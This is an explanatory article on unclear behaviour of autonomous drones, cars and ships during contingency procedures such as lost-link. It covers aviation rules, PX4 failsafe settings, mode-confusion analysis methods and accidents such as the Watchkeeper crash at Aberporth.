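# Unclear behaviour of autonomous systems during contingency procedures, and how feedback to operators reduces it

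## What is a contingency procedure, and what does its supervisor need to know?

A contingency procedure is a preplanned response that an autonomous system carries out when a defined failure or abnormal condition occurs. For example, a drone may fly home after losing its radio link, an automated car may pull onto the hard shoulder after a sensor fails, and an uncrewed ferry may stop and hold its position when it loses contact with the shore. Many such systems have a human supervisor, on board or remote, who has to work out what the system is doing from a screen, an alarm or the vehicle's movement. Often the supervisor knows that a plan exists but cannot tell which part of it is under way or when the next part will start.

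Designers write these procedures because the failures behind them will happen sooner or later. In *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, Shively, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) told a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, that nobody can guarantee a control link 100 per cent of the time. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe contingencies as "known unknowns" in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of methods for automated cars. Engineers know at design time what form the event will take, but not when it will happen, how likely it is or how it will unfold.

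Zheng and colleagues define a contingency formally, as a switch between discrete modes. Put into words, the two central lines of their model are:

- next state = f_mode (current state, command)
- next mode = T (current state, current mode, outside events)

The state includes the car's position and speed, and the command is what the controller tells the steering and brakes to do. The subscript on f matters most for a human observer, because the same command at the same position and speed moves the car differently if the mode differs, for instance after a tyre has burst. The second line includes outside events, such as a sensor fault at an unpredictable moment, so even the car's own controller cannot calculate in advance when the mode will change.

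Their modes include conditions in the surrounding traffic, such as another driver's commitment to cutting in. Human-factors researchers usually use "mode" more narrowly, to mean an internal state of the system that determines how it responds to a given input. Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the system is in one mode while it is in another. Behavioural ambiguity is a wider condition, in which everything the operator can see and knows is compatible with two or more different next actions by the system, and it can occur even when the operator has no false beliefs.

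The other basic terms can be applied across different kinds of vehicle, though imperfectly, because "lost link" comes from aviation and "minimal risk manoeuvre" from road vehicles.

| Term | Meaning | Drone | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency procedure | A response planned in advance to a defined failure or abnormal condition | Flies home after the radio link fails | Pulls over after a sensor fails | Holds position after losing contact with the shore |
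| Trigger | The condition, often with a timer, that starts the procedure or moves it to its next step | 45 seconds without a signal | The driver does not respond to a request to take over | Two position sensors disagree by more than a set distance |
| Mode | An internal state that determines how the system responds to the same input | Manual flight or automatic return | Lane-keeping on or off | Autopilot following a heading or a track |
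| Lost link | Loss of the command link, the telemetry link or both | The remote pilot's station loses the aircraft | A remote centre loses a driverless taxi | A shore control centre loses an uncrewed vessel |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | The manoeuvre that brings an automated vehicle to a stable stopped state when it cannot continue its trip | Nearest equivalent: landing on the spot | Slows and stops on the shoulder | Nearest equivalent: stopping and holding position |
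| Operator | The person responsible for supervising the system, who may be able to intervene | Remote pilot | Person in the driver's seat, or a remote supervisor | Officer on the bridge or ashore |
| Third party | Someone who must act on the system's behaviour without controlling it | Air traffic controller | Police officer at the roadside | Watch officer on a nearby vessel |
| Feedback | Any information from or about the system that tells a person its state, its reasons or its next action | A "link lost" alert | A dashboard message with a countdown | The planned track on a chart display |

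A minimal risk manoeuvre ends in a stopped state called the minimal risk condition. A car can often reach it within seconds by braking. A fixed-wing aircraft can reach such a state only on the ground, which helps to explain why lost-link procedures take so long and have so many steps.

### A drone loses its link, step by step

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines lost link in its *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) as a situation in which the pilot cannot control the aircraft and, as a result, the aircraft will perform a predictable or planned manoeuvre. Aviation has a separate word, flyaway, for an aircraft that is out of the pilot's control and does something unplanned, though the two can look the same to anyone who has not seen the plan.

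Somebody therefore has to load a plan before take-off. For example, the equipment maker Topcon has the pilot of a small drone choose one of three link-loss procedures each time they switch it on. The following sequence is typical for a larger drone flying among other aircraft under air traffic control.

1. The link drops, and the control station alerts the pilot. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), a set of standards for the command-and-control (C2) link, counts a link as interrupted even if it is only too slow or its data are unreliable, so some signals may still get through. Branch: the failure may affect commands, telemetry or both.

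2. A timer runs. ICAO's term for its length is the "lost C2 link decision time". One value will not suit every flight: Shively and colleagues note that a brief interruption near an airport may justify starting the procedure, while over an ocean a longer wait may be acceptable. The drone manufacturer Skydio lets the operator set the timeout. While it runs, a Skydio drone that is flying an automated task continues the task, and one in manual mode stops and hovers. Branch: if the link returns before the timer expires, the flight goes back to normal, and an outside observer may never have noticed anything.

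3. The timer expires and the transponder changes its code. A transponder is a radio on the aircraft that answers radar with a four-digit code, which the controller sees on screen, and 7400 means that an uncrewed aircraft has lost its link. Branch: the aircraft may send a different code. The FAA's *N JO 7110.724 5-2-9 UAS Lost Link* (2016), the notice that introduced 7400 to American controllers, warned that some drones would go on sending 7600, the older code for radio failure. That is a misleading substitute, because 7600 implies a pilot who can still see and steer, as Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* explains.

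4. The aircraft holds, continues or turns. Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *UAS Contingency Management*, took three lost-link procedures from actual practice: turn back after one minute, turn back after eight minutes, or keep to the programmed course. Their simulated aircraft cruised at 110 knots. Eight minutes after the failure, an aircraft that turned back at one minute and an aircraft that is only now turning would be about 26 nautical miles apart, leaving aside the time that the turn itself takes. Branch: the choice can depend on the phase of flight. In an archived manual of the delivery company DroneUp, a drone that loses the pilot's control station on its way home simply carries on. On its way out, it holds above the delivery location until its battery runs low.

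5. The aircraft flies to a programmed point, perhaps climbing first, and may circle there. Branch: the link may come back during this leg. Under ICAO's standards the return of the signal is then not enough, and the pilot must take some action before the flight counts as normal again. The aircraft can be back in contact and still be following the procedure.

6. The aircraft returns to base, lands elsewhere or ends the flight. The FAA requires flight termination if the link cannot be re-established; Shively and colleagues list a controlled impact and ditching among the methods. Branch: a second failure can change the ending. If a DroneUp drone loses satellite positioning as well as its link, it lands where it is, and the wind may carry it sideways on the way down.

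ICAO adopted its standards for the link in 2021, but they do not apply yet. Their text gives November 2026 as the starting date, but Diotalevi, who represents the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA on the ICAO panel, reports a postponement to November 2028. Code 7400 is already in use in the United Kingdom, where controllers have used it since 7 May 2026 under the Civil Aviation Authority's instruction *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026). ICAO has also added it to its list of codes, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Summary of Amendments Amendment 92 to Annex 10 Vol IV* (2026).

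### Losing commands and losing telemetry

Much of what the operator can know after step 1 depends on which direction of the link has failed. The uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and the downlink, which carries telemetry (data on the aircraft's position and condition) back to the control station, can fail independently.

If only the uplink fails, the pilot cannot steer the aircraft but can still monitor it. The pilot may see it start its turn on the display and can tell controllers by telephone. If only the downlink fails, commands may still reach the aircraft, but the pilot gets no confirmation that they worked. It is also less clear whether the contingency procedure will start. The FAA's 2016 notice counts the failure of either direction as lost link, but an aircraft that is still receiving commands will not react to the failure unless its designers also made loss of the downlink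 a trigger.

When the downlink is lost, the display may keep showing the aircraft's last reported position. DroneUp lists this "stale telemetry" among the signs of a lost link. An operator can easily mistake the frozen symbol for that of a hovering aircraft.

Military crews have lost aircraft in this condition. On 10 July 2011, an MQ-1B Predator over Afghanistan lost its return link, the military term for the downlink. The crew could not restore it, the aircraft never returned to base, and the U.S. Air Force presumed it had crashed. In another accident, described by the U.S. Department of Defense, an MQ-9 crew changed the starting point of the aircraft's emergency mission and tried to send the new version. Later, while the aircraft was on final approach, the control station lost the downlink because another MQ-9 on the ground was transmitting at high power. Without telemetry, a crew cannot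 directly check which plan the aircraft is carrying out.

Shively and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that remote pilots treat each command as possibly their last contact with the aircraft for some time. A pilot who thinks this way will not turn the aircraft towards rising ground if avoiding the ground would require a second command.

### What the supervisor needs to know

Pilots ask three questions about automation: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? The questions are usually credited to Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who studied airline crews as their cockpits became automated in the 1980s. They apply equally to a drone on a lost-link route or a car that has begun to brake.

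In the 1990s, the engineer Mica Endsley similarly divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. An air traffic controller who sees 7400 appear beside a drone has perceived the change. A controller who knows the code also understands that the link has failed and that the timer has probably run out. The code does not show the route, the height or when the first turn will occur, so the controller cannot use it to reach the third level or answer Wiener's third question.

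The levels do not have to come in order. A pilot without telemetry perceives almost nothing but may still correctly anticipate the next hour from the plan loaded before take-off. This works only if the plan the pilot has in mind matches the one in the aircraft and the pilot knows when the timer started. Even then, the plan alone is often not enough to predict what the aircraft will do, partly because of the branches described above. Feedback about what the system will do next, where and when, is called intent information.

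### Operators and third parties

Who needs this information, and how soon, depends on what they can do with it. An operator who can intervene, by restoring the link, choosing another landing place or taking the steering wheel, needs feedback while intervention is still possible. An operator can also lose the ability to intervene during the procedure. A remote pilot whose uplink has failed remains responsible for the aircraft but cannot command it, and until control returns, the pilot's most useful job may be to tell other people what the aircraft is going to do. Under British rules, the pilot contacts the air traffic units concerned, reports on the state of the link and, if control returns, coordinates the aircraft's further movements with them.

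A third party never had that power. A controller cannot move the drone and can only move everyone else, which takes time, since it means speaking to other pilots and to the controllers of neighbouring airspace. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, summarise what controllers told FAA researchers they want to know:

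- whether the drone has lost its link, shown by its transponder code
- how long the link will have been down before that code appears
- where the aircraft will go
- how long after the code appears it will start to manoeuvre
- what will happen if the link never comes back

The transponder provides only the first of these. The rest has to reach the controller another way, and researchers have asked controllers in simulators how early it must arrive.

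PointSixtyFive's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, an unofficial copy of the FAA's instructions to controllers, states that a lost-link procedure in the United States should give controllers at least the route, orbit points, altitudes, communications procedures and places where the flight may end. In the United Kingdom, the company flying the drone briefs controllers before the flight, because the path after a lost link is unique to each operation and may be complex. If a drone shows transponder code 7400 and leaves the briefed path, or if the controller never received the drone's details, the UK CAA tells the controller to treat it as an unknown aircraft.

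## Why can the next action be unclear when the plan is already written?

A written plan specifies what a system will do under given conditions. To predict the next action, an operator also has to know whether the procedure has started, how far it has got, and the system's current sensor readings and settings. Operators often lack one of these pieces of information. They may also remember a different plan from the one on board, and some newer systems work out their response during the event, so there is no finished plan to remember.

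### Triggers and timers

An operator can easily miss the start of a failure because the vehicle may not react to it. When a drone running PX4, an open-source autopilot, stops receiving a signal from the pilot's hand controller, the software waits for a short timeout before it treats control as lost. Until then the drone keeps following the last stick position it received, so a pilot who was flying it forwards sees it carry on forwards, as it would with a working link. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* therefore tells users to keep this timeout short.

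After the timeout, a second delay begins for most failures: by default, the drone hovers for a set number of seconds before it flies home, lands or takes another action the user has selected. PX4's developers included this pause to give the user time to notice what is happening and override it. Users can set the pause to zero, or lengthen it for long-range flights so that an intermittent signal does not immediately send the drone home. A longer pause leaves more time to intervene, but without a visible countdown, the operator also spends longer not knowing when the drone will move.

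An air traffic controller may be unable to tell for several minutes what an aircraft that has lost its link will do next. In the three lost-link procedures that Fern and colleagues simulated, the aircraft turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or stayed on course and returned to its mission altitude after one minute. A controller who sees the aircraft still flying straight after two minutes can rule out the one-minute turn. But if the aircraft was already at its mission altitude, its movement doesn't show whether it will turn back at eight minutes or stay on course.

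### Hidden settings and outdated plans

The same failure can lead to different actions depending on a state that the display does not show. PX4 users can select flight modes in which the software ignores the loss of manual control. A drone in one of those modes continues its task, but in any other mode it hovers and then acts. Users also choose that action, such as loitering, landing or terminating the flight, and can disable it. A red link icon is therefore of little use to an operator who does not know the current mode and both settings, which a colleague may have chosen.

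Some operators cannot find out which branch of the plan applies even before take-off. In a PX4 forum thread, *Failsafe options for EK2 or GPS failure*, a user describes a copter with unreliable satellite positioning. When the position data failed during manual test flights, the copter switched from holding its position to holding only its height until the data recovered. The user wanted the same response during automatic flight, but a search had found only that the copter would most likely land or return, and either could be a problem near obstacles. The user was therefore testing a copter without knowing how it would respond in automatic flight to a fault it had already shown, though one post does not prove that the documentation lacks an answer.

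An operator's knowledge of the plan may also be out of date. The MQ-9 crew in the previous section had changed their aircraft's emergency mission before they lost telemetry. Without telemetry, they had no direct way to confirm which version the aircraft held.

Sometimes the manual describes the system incorrectly. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues compared how a pilot's guide and the software specification described an airliner's flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route. The two gave different conditions for the change from cruise to early descent, so a pilot who had memorised the guide could still have expected the change at the wrong moment. The researchers invented parts of the system, so their study can show how such a mismatch arises but not how common it is on real aircraft.

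### A plan that does not run

A return flight needs at least a usable position and a stored destination. If either is missing, the aircraft has to do something else. A software fault can also stop the return even when both are present.

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the Navy had programmed the aircraft to return to base if contact was lost, but it flew about 20 nautical miles the wrong way and entered restricted airspace near Washington, DC. The operators regained control after switching to another ground control station. That took about 30 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course*. The Navy blamed a software anomaly that had let the aircraft deviate from its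 programmed procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) attributed the incident to a software error combined with a user's action.

Journalists disagreed about what the helicopter should have done. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) reported that it was programmed to circle, while Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reported that it was programmed to land. These accounts could each be partly right, since a lost-link procedure can include a return, a period of circling and a landing. But an observer who knew only one of them could easily have been watching for the wrong next step, and would have taken longer to realise that the aircraft was not following any plan.

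### Modes that look alike

A hovering PX4 drone may be waiting out the delay before it flies home, or it may have finished its procedure, if the user selected loitering as the final action. The two states look identical from the ground, so someone watching the drone can't tell whether it will leave within seconds or stay where it is.

Displays can cause the same problem. A pilot can set a navigation display to "North Up", with north always at the top of the screen, or to "Track Up", with the aircraft's direction of travel at the top. When the aircraft is flying south, the top of the screen is north in the first setting and south in the second. Confusion between the two settings may have contributed to the crash of a Thai Airways A310 in Nepal after the crew had abandoned a landing, according to Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005). If so, even correct information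 about the aircraft's position could have misled the crew.

### Plans that the system computes during the event

In every case so far, somebody had chosen the response before the failure. Some automated cars instead compute it as they drive. Zheng and colleagues distinguish reactive planners, which apply a fallback only after detecting an event, from proactive planners, which prepare for several outcomes before it is clear which will happen.

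Suppose an automated car approaches a junction where another car may either yield or turn across its path. A proactive planner computes a tree of possible futures, with one branch for driving on and one for stopping. Both branches follow the same path up to a "branching time", so until then a passenger cannot tell from the car's movement which one it will take. An engineer with full access to the software could not tell either, because the outcome depends on what the other driver does. At this stage, anyone can know at most the branches and the condition that will decide between them.

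When the car decides to act can also depend on a number that people inside do not see. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a planner that assumes another driver will cut in once the estimated probability exceeds 0.95. A small change in the estimate that crosses this threshold can visibly change the car's behaviour.

How much this matters depends on the type of failure. Zheng and colleagues review research in which engineers mostly handle internal faults, such as a failed sensor, with predefined fallbacks, and use branching plans for uncertain traffic. For a lost link, the fixed plan is still more relevant than the branching one.

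Frequent replanning also makes a supervisor's job harder, even if the display is accurate. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) lists unstable output among the ways communication between a person and an autonomous system can fail. Output is unstable if a small change in the input changes it a lot. The paper's example is an imaginary tool that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers and keeps changing its recommendation. A drone that picks a new landing site whenever its wind estimate shifts slightly would cause similar trouble, because the operator might still be reading one plan when the next replaced it. One remedy is hysteresis, which means requiring a larger change before the system switches back.

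### A formal test of the display

In 2002 Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion published a method for checking whether a display, together with what the operator has learned, is enough to predict a machine's modes. The analyst starts with a machine model, which lists the machine's states and the events that move it between them, including events the operator does not cause, such as a timer expiring. The analyst then writes down what the interface shows in each state and what the operator believes about the states and events. These beliefs, which usually come from a manual or a training course, form the user model. The analyst also decides which differences between states matter for the task, since an operator does not need to follow everything the computer does.

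A simplified drone with a single link light can serve as an example.

| Machine state | Link light | What the aircraft does | Possible events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Green | Obeys the pilot | Signal lost: goes to Waiting |
| Waiting | Red | Hovers while a timer runs | Signal back: goes to Normal. Timer expires: goes to Returning |
| Returning | Red | Flies home | Signal back: goes to Reconnected |
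| Reconnected | Green | Still flies home | Pilot takes over: goes to Normal. Signal lost: goes to Returning |

The Reconnected state reflects the ICAO rule that the return of the signal does not by itself end the lost-link procedure. The pilot might have learned a simpler rule, that green means "I am in control" and red means "the aircraft is following its lost-link procedure".

Degani and Heymann's method runs the two models side by side and looks for a point where they disagree:

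1. The signal fails. The machine goes to Waiting and the light turns red. The pilot believes that the procedure is under way, which is correct.
2. The timer expires. The machine goes to Returning, but the light stays red. The pilot's belief is still correct, though it no longer settles what will happen when the signal comes back.
3. The signal comes back. The machine goes to Reconnected and the light turns green. The pilot believes that control has returned, but the aircraft is still flying home.

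Degani and Heymann call the last combination an error state. Their method also detects events missing from the user model, and here it would show that the pilot has never learned about the separate step of taking over.

A display fails if the operator cannot tell two machine states apart and the same event can lead from them to importantly different results. For example, Waiting and Returning both show a red light, but if the signal comes back, the pilot regains control from Waiting and not from Returning.

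A second indicator that reads "off", "waiting" or "returning" would give each of the four states its own combination of signals. A simpler display would not be enough for this machine, because the aircraft responds differently in Waiting and Returning when the signal comes back, the pilot can take over in Reconnected but not in Waiting or Returning, and Normal is the only state in which the aircraft already obeys the pilot. If the telemetry has also failed, the control station can only use its own clock to estimate when Waiting changes to Returning, and that clock has to match the timer on the aircraft.

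PX4's developers provide something close to a public machine model, the *Failsafe Simulation*, a web page that runs the same failsafe code as the drone. The user enters the settings, the type of vehicle and the current conditions, and the page shows the resulting action, including any delay. This removes much of the guesswork when preparing a flight, but during a failure the operator may not know all the inputs. The page also uses the latest version of the code, while the drone may be running an older one.

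The formal test has a similar weakness, because it compares descriptions of a machine rather than examining the machine itself. An analyst who had modelled the Fire Scout from its intended procedure would have included the return to base and could have approved the display. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu) describes formal verification as a way to prove that a suitably scaled model of a system has or lacks a given property. Scaling the model is hard. *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) uses as its test case a pump with which hospital patients control their own doses of painkiller. Bolton and Bass had to simplify their first models of this fairly small device because the models were too large for the verification software.

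### Design features that cause mode confusion

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies system safety, and her colleagues looked for design features that tend to cause mode confusion, rather than checking every path through a machine. They identified six categories of these features. The lost-link examples below illustrate the categories but don't come from their work.

| Category | Meaning | Lost-link illustration |
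|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | One indication or input can mean different things | A green link light appears both in normal flight and while the aircraft is still flying home |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar situations call for different actions or produce different responses | The drone returns after a lost link in one mode and carries on in another |
| Indirect mode change | The automation changes mode without a command from the operator | A timer expires and the aircraft turns for home |
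| Operator authority limits | The system blocks or overrides some of the operator's commands | The aircraft ignores the stick until the pilot formally takes over |
| Unintended side effects | A command changes something that the operator did not mean to change | Moving the landing point also moves the lost-link destination |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | The operator does not receive the information needed to follow the system | The screen does not show which stored plan is active |

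Rodriguez and colleagues, including Leveson, applied the categories to their partly invented flight management system. One of their examples resembles a small contingency procedure. An aircraft descending along a planned path picks up too much speed. If it exceeds a speed limit at 750 feet above the altitude where the limit applies, the system levels the aircraft off until its speed has fallen to three knots below the limit, then resumes the descent.

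The pilot commands neither change, so both are indirect mode changes. A message about the speed limit appears on the pilot's control unit and later disappears, but the panel that announces the active flight modes doesn't change. A pilot can therefore know that the aircraft is too fast without knowing that the system has stopped the descent by design. The researchers suggested adding explicit "stop descent" and "begin descent" alerts. The system would still change modes by itself, but the pilot would be more likely to notice.

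One example of inconsistent behaviour involves two messages that look like a pair. "ADD DRAG" appears when the aircraft is more than five knots too fast, and the pilot has to extend the speed brakes. "REDUCE DRAG" appears when it is more than five knots too slow, but the pilot does not have to act, because the system automatically adds thrust once the aircraft is ten knots too slow. A pilot who has learned how to respond to one message may draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

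A designer can use the categories to find features that might confuse an operator, but a feature that fits a category will not necessarily cause a mistake. For example, every timed lost-link procedure includes an indirect mode change, because the timer is meant to act when the pilot cannot. Rodriguez and colleagues leave it to human-factors specialists to judge whether a feature is a real hazard. More recent work from Leveson's group, *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023), adapts a broader hazard-analysis method to trace how an operator's inaccurate mental model can lead to an inappropriate action that causes a loss.

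### Measuring how much is unclear

Degani and Heymann's test gives a yes or a no, and Leveson's categories give a list. Neither puts a number on how uncertain an operator is at a particular moment. Rodriguez and colleagues mention a proposal by Vakil and Hansman to use predictability as a measure of a system's complexity. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, can do something similar for a single decision:

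H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of each possible next action a, and the result is in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and zero means the next action is certain.

Suppose a drone's lost-link timer is about to expire. Given the plan and what the operator knows of the conditions, the aircraft will hold its position with probability 0.5, fly to a rally point (a meeting place chosen in advance) with probability 0.3, or return home with probability 0.2. The entropy of these probabilities is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464, or about 1.49 bits. This is close to the maximum of 1.58 bits, which occurs when all three actions are equally likely.

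If a display shows only whether the aircraft is holding, no uncertainty remains in the half of cases when it is. In the other half, the rally point has a probability of 0.6 and home 0.4, which leaves 0.97 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is about 0.49 bits, so the display removes one bit, about two thirds of the original uncertainty. A designer could use the same calculation to compare displays before building them, if realistic probabilities were available from flight records or operators' own estimates.

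Entropy does not measure how much the uncertainty matters. If an aircraft is equally likely to turn after one minute or after eight, the entropy is one bit. It would also be one bit if the options were 60 and 61 seconds, a difference hardly any controller would care about. Rare branches also add little to the total, even when they are serious. If an aircraft has a 1 per cent chance of making an immediate crash landing and a 99 per cent chance of taking one other action, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

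A more serious problem is that an operator's belief can have very low entropy and still be wrong. For example, a pilot might give a probability of 0.95 to the aircraft returning home and 0.05 to it landing on the spot. The entropy of this belief is only 0.29 bits, which looks excellent. The surprise of an event is −log₂ of the probability that the person gave it, so if the aircraft then lands on the spot, the pilot's surprise is −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits.

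Uncertainty and confident error therefore need separate measures. Researchers can detect confident error by asking operators for their probabilities before each event and averaging the surprise over many events. If the aircraft returns home 95 times in 100, as the pilot's estimate of 0.95 implies, the average surprise is 0.29 bits, the same as the entropy. If it returns home only half the time, the average surprise rises to about 2.2 bits, of which 1 bit comes from the aircraft's real unpredictability and 1.2 bits from the pilot's mistaken belief.

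Pilots who know they are unsure what the system will do next have a reason to check the plan, call a colleague or keep the area clear. Those who are confidently wrong have no such reason, and may not look at a display that would correct the mistake.

### Attention, memory and time pressure

The calculations above assume that operators notice every change on the display and remember what it means. Rodriguez and colleagues took their user model from a pilot's guide, so it describes a pilot who remembers everything in the guide. They acknowledge that people use automation differently over time.

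Operators are especially likely to forget contingency procedures because they seldom see them run. The psychologist Denis Javaux, who also used state machines to represent what pilots know, argued that conditions people rarely meet tend to drop out of their mental models. A pilot whose link has always come back before the timer expired has seen Waiting lead to Normal many times, but never to Returning. After a few years, the pilot may be using a simpler model that leaves out the transition to Returning, whatever the manual contains. An analyst can allow for this by rerunning the formal test with the rare transitions deleted from the user model, but somebody has to guess which ones pilots have forgotten.

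Attention is harder to represent. In the overspeed example, the message appears on one panel while the pilot may be looking at another. A model that updates the pilot's beliefs as soon as the message appears will miss cases where the pilot hasn't seen it. Similarly, PX4's hover delay protects users only if they notice that the drone has stopped.

A display can pass every formal test and still take the operator too long to understand. Larwood and colleagues distinguish this failure from one in which the operator cannot understand the output at all. If a drone will turn in ten seconds, an explanation that takes twenty seconds to read comes too late, even if it is complete and accurate. They suggest that if this happens repeatedly, operators may start to ignore the system or accept its output without understanding it.

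People can also cope with more ambiguity than a formal analysis would suggest. The twelve retired controllers in the experiment by Fern and colleagues did not know in advance that the simulated drone would lose its link, but the type of contingency did not significantly affect their workload or how well they kept aircraft apart. When asked whether the procedure had made the aircraft act predictably, they gave an average rating of 3.56 out of 5, between neutral and mild agreement. However, they were very experienced in that airspace, and each trial included only one drone and no scripted conflicts with other traffic. An effect could still appear among less experienced controllers or in more difficult traffic.

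## What has happened when crews misread an automatic recovery?

In the accidents described here, operators acted on a wrong idea of what a vehicle's automatic recovery was doing or could do. In Wales in 2018, a crew cut the engine of a drone that was climbing for another landing attempt. In Arizona in 2006, a crew counted on an automatic climb after the engine had stopped. In 1998, controllers of the solar observatory SOHO switched off a gyroscope that was correctly measuring its spin, and soon lost contact with the spacecraft.

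### A go-around taken for a landing

The Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone that the British Army bought from the French company Thales. Its automatic landing system follows a fixed series of stages, and a display in the ground control station shows the pilots the current stage. After touchdown, the next two stages should be "ground contact" and "free roll". If the system does not detect ground contact within a set period, it aborts the landing and begins a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away to try again. The pilot can also abort a landing manually.

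On 13 June 2018, a crew at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth, was flying aircraft WK050 on the fourth of six planned training flights. Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022) reconstruct the landing in *Maritime autonomous surface ships*, using the UK Defence Safety Authority's accident report of February 2019. Crosswind gusts had reached 15 knots, so the first pilot, who monitored the aircraft's systems, decided to return early in case landing took several attempts. The second pilot watched for warnings and followed the aircraft's video feed.

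The aircraft touched down beyond its planned landing point, drifted to the right and went onto the grass. The landing system had not detected ground contact, so it aborted the landing, and the aircraft powered up its engine and climbed.

A red caption on the pilots' display showed the automatic abort, but no sound accompanied it. The flight mode, altitude, rate of climb and artificial horizon on the display also indicated a go-around. Nobody in the control station noticed, according to Lynch and colleagues' review *What factors may influence decision making in the operation of Maritime autonomous surface ships*. The crew were watching the video, which showed a full screen of grass. They had turned the camera backwards before touchdown, a standard step that protects it from insects and debris. From that angle, the aircraft still seemed stationary and close to the ground after it had begun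 to climb.

Air traffic control had meanwhile radioed that the aircraft had touched down and was right of the centreline. The crew concluded that it had landed and run off the runway. The first pilot commanded an abort and then pressed the engine cut button twice. The aircraft was actually about 40 feet up, and it glided across a road and hit a tree.

Lynch and colleagues give enough intervals to place the main events in seconds, counted from the automatic abort.

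| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The crew sees the aircraft leaving the runway |
| 0 s | The landing system aborts the landing and begins a go-around |
| +4 s | The first pilot commands a manual abort, and the aircraft does not respond |
| +6 s | The first pilot cuts the engine |

Elsewhere in the paper, Lynch and colleagues put the manual abort two seconds after the automatic one, not four. Four seconds fits better with their other figures, which are six seconds for the whole emergency and two seconds between the manual abort and the engine cut. In either case, the pilot tried to abort a landing that the aircraft had already aborted.

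This may be why nothing seemed to happen when he gave the command. An aircraft that is already going around changes little when ordered to go around. A crew who believed it was on the grass could easily have taken the lack of response as a fault, and as a reason to try something stronger.

The official report found that the crew caused the accident by pressing the engine cut. According to UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*, the report found that if the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed its go-around and they could have commanded another approach. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* states the opposite, that the aircraft would have completed the go-around if the crew had taken control.

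The crew's belief was understandable because the wheels had touched the runway, but the landing software had never entered its "landed" state. An earlier Watchkeeper, WK006, crashed in 2015 through the opposite error, when its software treated it as landed while it was still in the air. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reports that WK006's onboard systems drove it into the runway with its nose 35 degrees down. Another Watchkeeper had crashed in similar circumstances in 2014, after its crew used an override to make sure it landed before a storm arrived. Both the software and the crew therefore had to infer whether a Watchkeeper had landed, and either could be wrong.

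### Why cutting the engine made sense to the crew

To explain the decision from the crew's point of view, Lynch and colleagues used the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed in 1976. The model treats a decision as part of a loop. Information from the world activates a "schema", an organised expectation built from past experience. The schema guides what the person does, and the action affects what information the person gets next.

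A team of human-factors practitioners and four outside experts, each with 18 to 40 years of experience, sorted the contents of the accident report into "world", "schema" and "action" and arranged them along the timeline. They built one model of what happened and another of what should have happened.

In the first model, each new piece of information fits what the crew already believed. Aircraft had drifted off the centreline at this airport before, so the drift did not alarm anyone. The radio call about touchdown matched a normal landing. When the crew saw grass, they only had to change their belief from "landed on the runway" to "landed on the grass". They also knew from the aircraft's landing trials that it slowed much faster on grass than on the runway, so they believed they had to cut the engine quickly.

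The crew's two relevant emergency checklists (flight reference cards) also gave engine cut as the immediate action. Neither included a step to check first that the aircraft was in free roll. The pilot more or less followed the written response, but the aircraft was not in the situation it was meant for.

The second model is the same as the first until the radio call about touchdown. The pilots then look at the display for "ground contact" and "free roll", see the automatic abort instead, and realise that the aircraft is going around. Lynch and colleagues conclude that the main difference was where the pilots were looking.

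I find this comparison more useful for locating the missing information than for judging the crew.

It identifies the display that would have corrected the pilots' mistaken belief, but they had about six seconds to look at it, and one of the clues was the absence of a message they expected. They were also confident in that belief.

The study has other limits, most of which Lynch and colleagues acknowledge. They worked from the accident report and expert discussion, so they partly inferred what the crew expected. Anyone who builds such a model after a crash already knows which caption mattered. Sorting evidence into "world" and "schema" also takes judgement. Thales UK, part of the group that sold the aircraft, helped fund the research. Three of the five authors had Thales affiliations, though their criticism of the display does not obviously favour the company.

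Outsiders can check only part of the original evidence. When the Ministry of Defence (2019) released the report under freedom of information law, it removed some passages, partly because a contractor's technical details were commercially sensitive.

### Nogales: a climb without an engine

The Watchkeeper would have recovered if its crew had left it alone. By contrast, a Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 after its crew left it to carry out an automatic recovery that it could no longer perform. US Customs and Border Protection was using the drone to patrol the Mexican border, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

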